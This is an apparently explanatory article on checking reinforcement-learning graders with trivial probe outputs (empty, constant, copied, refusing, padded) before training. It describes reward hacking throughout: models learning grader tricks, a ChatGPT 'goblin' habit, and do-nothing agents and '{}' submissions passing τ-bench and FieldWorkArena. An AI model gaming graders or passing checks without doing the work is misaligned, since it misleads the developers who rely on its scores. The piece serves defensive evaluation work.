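# Testing reward functions with trivial outputs before training

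## How a grader's mistakes become a model's habits

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an AI agent that sends only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some of those tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result in those cases is an unchanged booking database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

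That figure is a benchmark score, and nobody in the study trained a model on it. But reinforcement learning uses the same kind of program to score a model's attempts at a task, then updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A program that credits empty replies makes a benchmark's leaderboard wrong, and if it is used in training, it can produce a model that sends empty replies. Developers can easily check for this before training by scoring some outputs that do no work.

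A task is a problem plus what is needed to grade it, such as an answer key or a set of tests. An output is a response to a task, from a single number to a long series of actions in a database. A policy is any rule that produces outputs from tasks. The word usually means the model in training, but a one-line script that returns an empty string is also a policy and can be scored the same way. The reward function turns an output into the number that training tries to raise, and the grader is the program or model inside it that decides whether the output is good. Many papers call the grader a verifier, and use the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a checker or test suite supplies the reward.

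A reward function can score more than whether the answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a reward that adds two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. An output with a nonsensical answer still receives the format reward if it is formatted correctly.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders are answer checkers, which extract the final answer from the output, standardize its format and compare it with an answer key by matching strings, allowing a numeric tolerance or using symbolic algebra. Test suites instead run the output as a program on prepared inputs and check the results.

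State checks examine what an agent changed. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. Some graders combine methods. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench requires the final database to match the one correct outcome and uses substring matching to check that the agent's replies contain certain required information.

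When a task has no answer key or test, developers use other models to grade the output. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria. A learned reward model is trained on preference data (records of which of two answers people liked better) and gives an output a numerical score. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to exploitation in large training runs.

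Finally, similarity metrics measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a service the company is withdrawing, lists several, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping runs of words. One of its code samples uses string similarity to compare "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". The two sentences differ in meaning, but the output gets partial credit because two of its five words match the reference.

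All of these graders stand in for a fuller judgement that would be impractical to make thousands of times an hour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes what each one leaves out: a test suite covers only some of a program's requirements, a reward model reduces context-dependent preferences to one score, and a judge's verdict depends on how it interprets its instructions. A crude score can still rank outputs correctly for the task at hand. An omission causes trouble only if the optimiser can exploit it.

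### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is an incorrect output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The rates have different denominators, which Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, spells out: the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A common summary of the two is Youden's J:

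J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Suppose a grader marks 100 correct outputs and 100 incorrect ones. It rejects 10 of the correct ones and accepts 20 of the incorrect ones, so its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.10, its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.20, and J, which is 1 − FNR − FPR, is 0.70. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A J of 0 means that the verdicts carry no information about correctness, as with the placeholder grader in OpenAI's guide, which returns 1.0 for any output. A grader with a negative J accepts incorrect outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

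*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. An LLM grader accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50.

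In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training with a grader whose errors are random, except that their rate depends on whether the output is correct. Their mathematical model predicts that accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative. When they artificially flipped rewards while training a small model on Python problems, the change of direction appeared at J = 0, as predicted. The type of error also mattered somewhat. At a J of 0.3, runs with mostly false negatives finished at 16.0 and runs with mostly false positives at 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

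A grader with a respectable J can also reward more wrong outputs than correct ones. If the grader from the example above scores 1,000 attempts at a hard task, of which 100 are correct, it accepts 90 of the correct ones and 180 of the 900 incorrect ones. Two thirds of the rewarded outputs are then wrong, even though J is still 0.70.

J is an average over the outputs the grader scores, so a grader might wrongly accept only one incorrect output in a hundred overall but accept the empty reply every time. That matters a good deal if the empty reply is an exploitable false positive, meaning one that the model produces often enough for training to reinforce it.

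### What one lucky attempt does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has become a standard method for RLVR. One round on one task goes like this:

1. The current model produces a group of outputs for the same task (64 of them in DeepSeekMath).
2. The reward function scores each output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
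4. An update makes every token of an output with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an output with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. A cap limits the step, and a penalty holds the model near a reference version of itself.

The older method, PPO, needed a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. This saves memory and makes the credit for an attempt depend on how the others in its group scored.

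Now suppose a task is too hard for the model. All eight attempts are wrong, but the grader accepts one by accident, perhaps because the answer checker picked up a stray number that matched the key. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38.

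Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general form for pass-or-fail rewards. If the grader accepts a share p of the group, an accepted output gets √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight:

| Accepted out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
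| 2 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The weight depends only on the count. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the calculation uses neither the content of an attempt nor the model's confidence, so a rare accepted attempt gets a very large weight whether it was good or a fluke.

If the grader had rejected all eight attempts, the task would have contributed nothing to the update. Such groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that in one training run with groups of sixteen, nearly 45% of groups had no accepted output early on and about 35% still had none at the end. When the grader accidentally accepts an output on a task like this, that acceptance provides the task's entire training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a task's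 update scales with the standard deviation in the table, so one accidental acceptance in eight attempts gets about two thirds of the largest possible coefficient.

A false positive also reduces the credit that correct attempts receive. If one of the eight attempts is correct and the grader also accepts a wrong one, the correct attempt's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.73, and the wrong one gets the same 1.73. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) analyzes this effect and finds that the distortion across the group is worst when correct attempts far outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse.

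The row for seven acceptances describes a habit that has already taken hold. If seven attempts use a trick that the grader accepts and the eighth tries to solve the problem and fails, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. Variants of the algorithm shrink the advantages without changing their signs. Dr. GRPO, for instance, skips the division by the standard deviation, which gives a single accepted attempt out of eight an advantage of 0.875, still positive.

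### From accident to habit

Mroueh also analysed the effect of repeated rounds, assuming that each round finds the best possible policy. After each round, the odds that the grader accepts an output equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(βσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of rewards in the previous round and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference. (This omits a small constant that keeps the formula well behaved.) In the one-in-eight case with β set to 1, the odds of 1 to 7 grow by a factor of about 20, so acceptance rises from 12.5% to roughly 75% in a single round. Real runs take many small steps, but Mroueh proves that in the idealised setting the acceptance rate settles above where it began.

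Mroueh calls this amplifying the probability of success, where "success" means a reward of 1. The proof does not require the accepted outputs to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so wrong outputs remain a constant share of the accepted ones. A real network uses the same parameters for different outputs, so that share can change. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied when it grows. Part of their answer is a feedback loop in which accepted errors influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so their influence increases as their share grows. In a simulation, correctness improved with training when errors began as 10% of accepted outputs, improved and then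 declined when they began as 30%, and declined throughout when they began as 50%.

They then gave a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, the task of replacing a string of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits of the result, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the grader accepts and 40% outputs that it rejects, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the grader accepted 99.4% of the trained model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that training can make a model rely much more on a trick it has already seen, but not how often models find such tricks unaided.

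This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people optimise hard for it. Reward hacking does not require a scheming model, though the name misleadingly suggests one. As Wahi notes, the optimiser does not have to represent the grader's flaw. Repeatedly keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to make an error that was rare in the original model common.

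Commercial models pick up habits in the same way, and some of these habits don't involve failing at the task. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, the habit grew during training by nearly the same proportion in outputs produced without that setting.

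### What a trivial output can reveal

A developer who watches the reward during training may not notice any of this. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of a run (prompts, outputs, verdicts, gradients) is statistically the same whether every accepted output is correct or some are wrong, because correctness affects the run only through the grader. Detecting the errors therefore requires information from outside the run. Their remedy is to audit a sample of accepted outputs for true correctness, and auditing a quarter of them was enough to bring the digit model to 95.2% correct.

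Trivial outputs provide the same information with much less effort, since a designer knows before scoring an empty reply that it does not solve an equation. Ray argues more broadly that a reward function is partly software, with bugs that a model can learn during training, and that developers can measure those bugs before training starts. In the digit experiment, a script that copied the hint would have earned full marks on every prompt. An empty reply would have revealed nothing about the goblin reward, however, because that reward showed up in comparisons between answers that differed in their choice of words.

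For each documented failure, we can ask which of these mistakes someone could have seen by scoring trivial outputs first. A probe is a trivial policy run through the grader only to see what it scores, and its floor is its average score over a set of tasks. Probes fall into five main families. The empty probe returns nothing or takes no action. The constant or template probe gives the same answer to every task, which scores well when one label dominates the dataset, as OpenAI warns. The copying probe returns the task's own text or part of it, such as a hint or the unrepaired code. The refusal probe declines every task with the same polite message. The maximal-length probe fills the available space with padding or with every answer that might be right.

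## How to run a probe and read its score

A designer can write a probe from each of the five families as a one-line function:

```
empty(task)    = ""
constant(task) = "0"
copy(task)     = task.prompt
refuse(task)   = "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
longest(task)  = "0 1 2 3 4 ..." up to the length limit
```

The functions may use only what the model will see, which rules out the answer key. For an agent, the output is a series of actions, and the empty probe ends the episode at once. A short loop does the rest:

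```
for task in tasks:
    ref = grade(task, task.reference_solution)
    for probe in probes:
        r = grade(task, probe(task))
        save(task, probe, r.score, r.parse_status, r.error, ref.score)

floor[probe] = average of the probe's scores over all tasks

inspect by hand: every row with a score above zero, an error,
                 or a reference solution below full marks
```

Most of the difficulty is in `grade`, which has to be the same code that training will call, including answer extraction, the length limit, the timeout and any format bonus. For example, a developer who tested only the answer checker behind DeepSeek-R1 would miss the format reward given to a nonsensical answer.

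A small difference in how the code calls the grader can change the result. To work out the correct final state of a task, τ-bench's reward function resets the customer database, replays the reference solution and leaves the database in the resulting state. The benchmark's own runner has already recorded the agent's result by then, so its verdicts are unaffected. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a different harness, which scored each episode again after the session had ended. The database then held the reference solution's result, so an agent that said goodbye and changed nothing passed the database check. When Chen replayed the saved tool calls from 4,320 episodes on a clean database, database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. A do-nothing probe would have exposed this fault only if it had been run through Chen's harness.

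The record also needs to show whether the grader parsed the output. Ray ran 80 incorrect tool calls through jsonschema, an open-source validator. The validator accepted none of them, but it also parsed none, so the test didn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with the wrong contents. Ray recommends separately counting parse errors, schema rejections, rejections on meaning and acceptances. For the same reason, it helps to send each probe twice, once bare and once inside the box or tag from which the checker extracts the answer.

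### The reference solution as a control

A zero for the probe means little unless a correct output earns full marks on the same task. The two scores together narrow down the possible faults:

| Probe | Reference solution | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Full marks | Nothing, for this probe on this task |
| Zero | Zero | A grader that rejects everything, perhaps because of a missing file or a parser that never matches |
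| Above zero | Full marks | Credit for no work, or a task whose correct answer happens to be the probe's |
| Full marks | Below full marks | A wrong answer key or a reversed comparison |

Some benchmarks admit a task only after its reference solution passes. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark of API tasks, checked this by running 33 reference solutions under ten random seeds each, and all 330 runs passed. *Bank-World* (2026) adds a no-action control for each of its 50 banking tasks. For single-turn tasks, the control deletes the records an agent would have created and restores the ones it would have modified, then applies the grader's checks.

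The probe should also fail for the right reason. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a networked game engine, requires the unfinished starting project to compile and then fail on the behaviours that the task's author removed. A failure caused by a broken test fixture does not count. Some task collections cannot support this kind of control. In *Avalon-M1*, whose own tests require every stub to score about zero, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that one collection lacked the reference programs for 982 of its tasks.

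Chen measured what such controls catch by planting faults in three graders, two of them from τ-bench. A suite of eight checks detected 54 of 57 combinations of fault and grader. In 15 of those 54, the only check that worked was an episode that did nothing, or one that said the required words without changing the database. These 15 included graders that passed everything and graders that ignored the database. The reference solution caught nothing that the other checks missed, probably because Chen planted no fault that made a grader reject everything, which is the fault a reference solution is best at exposing. All three misses involved a grader that suppressed its own exceptions. The check meant to catch this fault recorded "not applicable", which is a good reason to inspect errors as well as non-zero scores.

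A reference solution tests only one correct output in one form. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) has six environments built around Indian payments, tax, travel and similar work, each with a scripted reference agent that should score 1.00. The payments grader read only the top level of an answer, which the instructions did not mention. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put the details one level down, and its score rises from 26 to 32 out of 50 if the grader accepts that layout. A reference agent written to suit the grader cannot reveal such false negatives. Chen's suite checks for them by requiring that a correct answer in an alternative spelling also pass.

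In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) build these controls into a pipeline that produces training tasks for agents that use a desktop computer. Language models write a task, its starting state and a grader. Another model then writes a successful end state and several near misses. The task enters the training set only if the starting state scores near zero, the successful state scores 1 and every near miss scores below 1. If a condition fails, the system returns the evidence to the model that wrote the grader, which tries again until the task passes or the repair budget runs out.

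The condition on near misses is fairly weak. A near miss can pass with a score of 0.9, which may be sensible partial credit. But if the model's other attempts at the task score 0.2, training will push the model towards the near miss.

### What to compare a floor with

Zero is the obvious score to compare a probe's result with when no trivial output deserves credit. Under the checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a task is flawed if a null agent scores above zero on it. Taken literally, that standard makes every task flawed if its correct outcome is to change nothing, such as the airline requests that company rules forbid. The grader may be working as intended on such a task, but the score does not show whether the agent understood the request.

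Sometimes a trivial policy's high score mainly changes how the score should be interpreted. The testbed in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) has a software gate that blocks any booking its records mark as a violation. With the gate on, a script that tries to book every request scores 1.00. The paper therefore treats the score as a measure of whether the gate's records are correct, not whether the agent follows the rules.

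Bathla proposes that agents that read nothing should solve no more than 25% of tasks. On the 50 payments tasks, an empty agent and one that always refused solved none, and one that gave the most common answer solved two. The limit is rather loose for training, since a grader could accept the empty reply on a fifth of tasks and stay within it. Bathla also reports that the public tax tasks fail this limit because a careless scripted agent scored 80% on them. But that agent read everything and made two slips, so its score is not a floor in the sense used here.

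Chance is the right comparison when a guess can be correct. On a question with four equally likely options, a constant answer earns 0.25 on average even with a correct grader. The chance level can vary within one kind of task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) includes a task that asks which of two bits is more common in a string, with ties counted as 1. Always answering 1 is correct 64% of the time for 8-bit strings and 52% of the time for 256-bit strings.

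The untrained model's average reward matters because GRPO reinforces outputs that beat their group's average. Kang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so an output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a refusal earns 0.3 on a task where the untrained model averages 0.1. If the model happens to refuse, the refusal has an advantage of about 0.2, and training makes it more likely. On a task where the model averages 0.6, the same refusal has an advantage of about −0.3, and training makes it less likely.

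This comparison has to be made task by task. If a probe has a floor of 0.25 and the model averages 0.5, the probe might still earn full marks on a quarter of the tasks, and those might be the ones the model cannot do. A more useful measure than the overall averages is the share of tasks on which the probe beats the model's average for that task.

The difference between the reference solution's score and the trivial output's score is the extra reward for doing the task. If a similarity metric gives a copied prompt 0.6 and the reference solution 0.7, doing the whole task adds only 0.1.

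### Rescaling so that the trivial baseline earns zero

A common correction puts these comparisons on one scale:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (maximum − floor)

The probe now earns 0 and a perfect output earns 1. In the bit-counting task, an accuracy of 0.70 becomes about 0.17 for 8-bit strings and just under 0.4 for 256-bit strings. Clustering researchers have long used the same idea, because even a random grouping matches part of the true one by chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the general form, with the expected score of a random model as the floor. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) applies the same scale to whole environments, with a random guess or a default recipe at 0 and the best result known to be attainable at 1.

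Scores below the floor become negative. *FactoryBench* (2026) keeps these negative scores, so a wrong answer to a four-option question earns −1/3 and random guessing averages zero. Scores can fall far below zero when the floor is close to the maximum. With a floor of 0.90 and a maximum of 0.91, a score of 0.88 becomes −2. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) limits each task's score to between −1 and 1 for this reason. If the probe earns the maximum, the formula divides by zero, and the designer has to repair the task or drop it.

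Rescaling makes averages easier to read, but it does not fix a grader that scores a probe above an honest attempt. Suppose a probe scores 0.4 on a task, an honest but incomplete attempt scores 0.3 and a full solution scores 1. The rescaled scores are 0, about −0.17 and 1, so the probe still scores higher than the honest attempt. Raising negative scores to zero would tie the two, which would remove the incentive to prefer the probe but also any credit for the attempt.

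The correction also doesn't change which outputs GRPO favours within a task. Subtracting a floor of 0.4 from every reward lowers the group's average by 0.4, so the advantages stay the same. Dividing by the remaining range changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change in size.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the floor is an average over tasks, so rescaling the score doesn't change which tasks an empty reply passes. On τ-bench's airline tasks, rescaling would turn the empty agent's 38% into a reported zero, but an empty reply would still pass the same 38% of tasks. To stop training from rewarding empty replies, the designer has to change those tasks or their grader.

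### What a clean result shows

Suppose a designer draws 300 tasks at random from a set of 100,000, and the grader rejects the empty reply on all of them. If the grader would accept the empty reply on a fraction q of the full set, the probability of seeing no acceptances in the sample is (1 − q)^300. This probability falls to 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. That is the 95% upper bound on q, so the full set could still contain about 1,000 tasks on which the grader accepts an empty reply.

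As a rule of thumb, the bound after n rejections and no acceptances is 3/n. Lowering it to ten bad tasks in 100,000 would take a sample of about 26,000 with no acceptances. If the grader compares strings, it is easier to run all 100,000. Sampling makes more sense when each verdict needs a fresh container or a call to an LLM judge. A judge can also give the same output different verdicts, so a single rejection does not show that it will always reject that output, even on the same task.

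The calculation assumes random sampling, which can miss a small group of tasks that share a fault. If one template produced 500 of the 100,000 tasks and all 500 accept the empty reply, a random sample of 300 misses all of them about 22% of the time. Sampling at least one task from every template would find the fault.

However large the sample, the bound covers only the probe that the designer ran. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a theory of what can go wrong with other policies. They compare the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward by looking at how each ranks policies. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

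J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their first theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability, as language models do. Over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same is true when the set is limited to policies that score close to the best possible, or to nearly deterministic ones.

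A grader that never reverses the true order of policies that always produce the same output can still score a worse policy above a better one when outputs are mixed. Suppose a task has three possible outputs. A full solution is truly worth 1, a partial solution 0.5 and a blank page 0, but a pass-or-fail grader gives them 1, 0 and 0. Among the three policies that always produce the same output, the grader ties the partial solution with the blank page but never reverses the true order. A policy that submits the full solution 30% of the time and a blank page otherwise averages 0.3 on both scales. Always submitting the partial solution is truly worth 0.5 but earns 0 from the grader, so the grader gives the worse policy the higher score.

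By this definition, many useful graders are hackable. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to reward hacking. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how likely or serious the damage is.

The second theorem, however, shows that for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, some non-constant proxy ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true reward but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line.

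If the grader scores the reference solution above every probe, it has ranked those pairs correctly, but this doesn't show how it would score other outputs. For example, a grader that accepts the reference solution and any reply containing the word "aardvark" would score the reference solution above all five probes at the start of this section, unless a prompt happened to contain that word. Adding a probe that contains "aardvark" would catch this flaw, but not others that the list doesn't test.

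Neither theorem applies to an actual language model. The finite result doesn't cover it because a neural network can represent infinitely many policies. The first theorem requires policies that fill some region of the space of all policies, and a network's policies don't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. For infinite sets that fill no such region, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a safe proxy and one that does not.

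### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

If no list of comparisons is complete, it makes sense to start with pairs that nobody would rank differently. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this method on published reward functions for self-driving cars. It is one of their eight sanity checks, four of which identify definite faults:

- The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, without a safeguard against distorting the real goal.
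- It ranks two trips differently from the way people agree they should rank.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- Trained policies have found a loophole in it.

Failing any of the other four is only a warning. These cover missing attributes, attributes that count the same outcome twice, rewards tuned by trial and error until the agent behaves well, and incomplete published descriptions.

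Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and found the first fault in at least 13. They studied ten of the papers in detail, and for nine of those they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher score.

Such a reward is easy to write by accident. If a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 10 for a collision, a car that crashes after 5 kilometres scores 40 points, while one that stays parked scores 0. Anyone could find this with simple arithmetic before training.

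A further check adds a successful trip and asks how much risk the reward function accepts. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and find the probability of success p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If success earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −900, then p is 0.9. Staying parked therefore has the same expected reward as a policy that crashes once for every nine successful trips. If the route is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that policy has one collision every 95 kilometres.

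None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest of them, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real-world standards do not apply.

The parked car is an empty probe. Comparing its score with the crash's also tests whether a harmful attempt scores below doing nothing, as it should. Many pass-or-fail graders cannot make this distinction because they give zero both to an agent that wrongly leaves a customer's booking unchanged and to one that deletes it.

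If the collision penalty is severe, a car that crashes often early in training may learn never to move, which is one argument for a lenient penalty. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but suggest starting from a better driving policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They see the true reward as part of the task's definition, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

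## Empty outputs and agents that do nothing

The empty probe comes in several versions, because a grader can reward a lack of work for different reasons:

| Why the grader rewards it | Version of the probe that shows it |
|---|---|
| The correct final state is the starting state, and the task requires no particular text | End the episode at once |
| The grader never compares the answer with the key | The smallest well-formed output, such as the empty JSON object `{}` |
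| An error or a timeout counts as a pass | An output that crashes the scoring code, and one that runs out of time |
| Failed attempts drop out of the average | The same two outputs, while counting how many tasks received a score |
| The grader checks only the form of the output | A file of the right shape with made-up values |

### Why inaction passes on τ-bench

τ-bench's grader checks the final database and the agent's replies, then multiplies the two results, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

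score = (final database = database after the reference actions) × (every required string appears in the agent's replies)

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The reference solution changes nothing and the list of required strings is empty, so an agent that ends the conversation immediately passes both checks.

The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), more than the 35% solved by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that printed the whole database passed 40% of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent also passed 6.0% of the retail tasks.

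The do-nothing agent does even better relative to other agents under pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 60% for one attempt but 13% for four. The do-nothing agent gets the same result every time, so it scores 38% for any k.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the retail test and found that an empty record of actions passes 5 of 115 tasks (4.3%), somewhat below Zhu and colleagues' figure. The same experiment replayed a successful conversation, which scored 1, and two damaged copies of it, one with a wrong database entry and one with a wrong answer, which both scored 0. A developer who ran only those three tests would have thought the grader sound, because it scored good and bad work correctly on a task that needed work.

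The effect of training a model on the airline tasks with GRPO would depend on how good the model already was. On the 19 tasks where doing nothing is right, an attempt that does nothing earns as much as one that looks up the ticket and explains the rule, and more than one that wrongly issues the refund. On the other 31, doing nothing earns 0, but training discourages it only if another attempt in the group succeeds. A weak model that never solves those 31 tasks gets no signal from them, so all its updates come from the 19 tasks. A stronger model would be rewarded for acting on some tasks and for doing nothing on others, and it might learn to guess which to do from the wording of a request, without ever opening the booking.

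### What later versions changed

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring in two releases of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. The October 2025 release still uses the product of the two checks for airline and retail tasks. In the March 2026 release, the scoring for 112 of the 114 retail tasks combines the database check with an LLM judge that has to confirm statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks contain any such statements. The airline tasks keep the original two checks.

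*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found substantive changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks between June 2025 and March 2026. The edits affect the simulated customer's instructions, the reference actions and the assertions, but the rules the agent has to follow are word for word the same.

The 38% therefore describes the original benchmark and may be wrong for the current one. Even after the revision, the empty agent still passes any airline task that requires no text and whose reference solution changes nothing. Running it once over 50 tasks would give its new score.

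### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' result is part of their work on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew its 43 items from 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use, from known grading failures and from their own experience. Some items concern task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Others concern outcome validity, meaning that a pass from the grader indicates that the agent succeeded. The rest cover what a benchmark's developers should report.

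Of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. One item asks whether a benchmark's developers report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, got credit for this, and its trivial agent was a search engine.

τ-bench did get credit for having reference solutions and for checking its answers by hand. Neither precaution could have exposed the problem. When the right action is no action, the reference solution and the empty agent leave identical databases, so one cannot pass without the other.

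The checklist also found a smaller floor in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the time. Some of WebArena's questions have no answer, so the answer key is "N/A", and the LLM judge accepts an empty reply as a match. This is more clearly a grader error than the τ-bench case, because the agent was supposed to report that there was no answer. It is also easier to fix, since the grader can reject blank replies before calling the judge.

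### When the grader never compares the answer

*FieldWorkArena* (Moteki, Masui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for agents that monitor and report safety and manufacturing incidents at real work sites. A team at the University of California, Berkeley later attacked it along with other benchmarks. The team's post, as quoted in Hacker News' *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, lists "sending {} to FieldWorkArena" among its simplest exploits. According to the newsletter learnagentic, in *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up*, the empty object passed all 890 tasks because the validator never checked responses against the correct answers.

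A reference solution would have passed too, so only a deliberately bad output could reveal the fault. If the harness rejects an empty string as invalid JSON, a developer might conclude that the grader works, whereas `{}` gets through the parser and reaches the step where the comparison should be. Wang and colleagues' checklist includes two code checks for this kind of fault, which confirm that every category of task goes through the full scoring process and that the program calls the validation functions it imports.

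A grader that accepts everything mostly wastes compute during training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt passes. The grader becomes harmful if some attempts fail for an unrelated reason, such as running out of time before sending a reply, because training then favours quick replies whatever they contain.

Graders that check only form are probably more common than graders that check nothing. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) audited collections of command-line tasks for training agents. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, tests and supporting files and gave one of eight verdicts. In TMax, the cleanest collection, it judged 35.8% of the tasks sound. It flagged another 40.4% because their verifiers were too weak and would pass a fabricated output with a plausible shape.

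Those verdicts are a model's opinion from reading the files, but a probe could test many of them directly. It would write a file with the right name, columns and data types, fill it with zeros and run the tests. A probe that writes no file would miss the weakness, because it would probably fail most of these tasks.

### Errors, timeouts and missing scores

Wang and colleagues describe a fault in the error handling of MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine learning competitions. The code that wraps every competition's scoring function catches any error and returns no score, and the code that runs next doesn't treat a missing score as a failure. A submission has to pass a format check before it can reach this fault, so an empty file is unlikely to expose it. A test submission needs the correct columns, filled with values that the scoring function can't handle.

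A missing score can also distort an average. An agent that solves 10 of 100 tasks and crashes on the other 90 would score 100% if the harness left crashes out of the denominator. Wang and colleagues warn against this omission in their checklist.

In training, the same mistake changes what the model learns. Suppose that one of eight attempts is correct, three are wrong and four time out. GRPO's advantages depend on what the code does with the timeouts:

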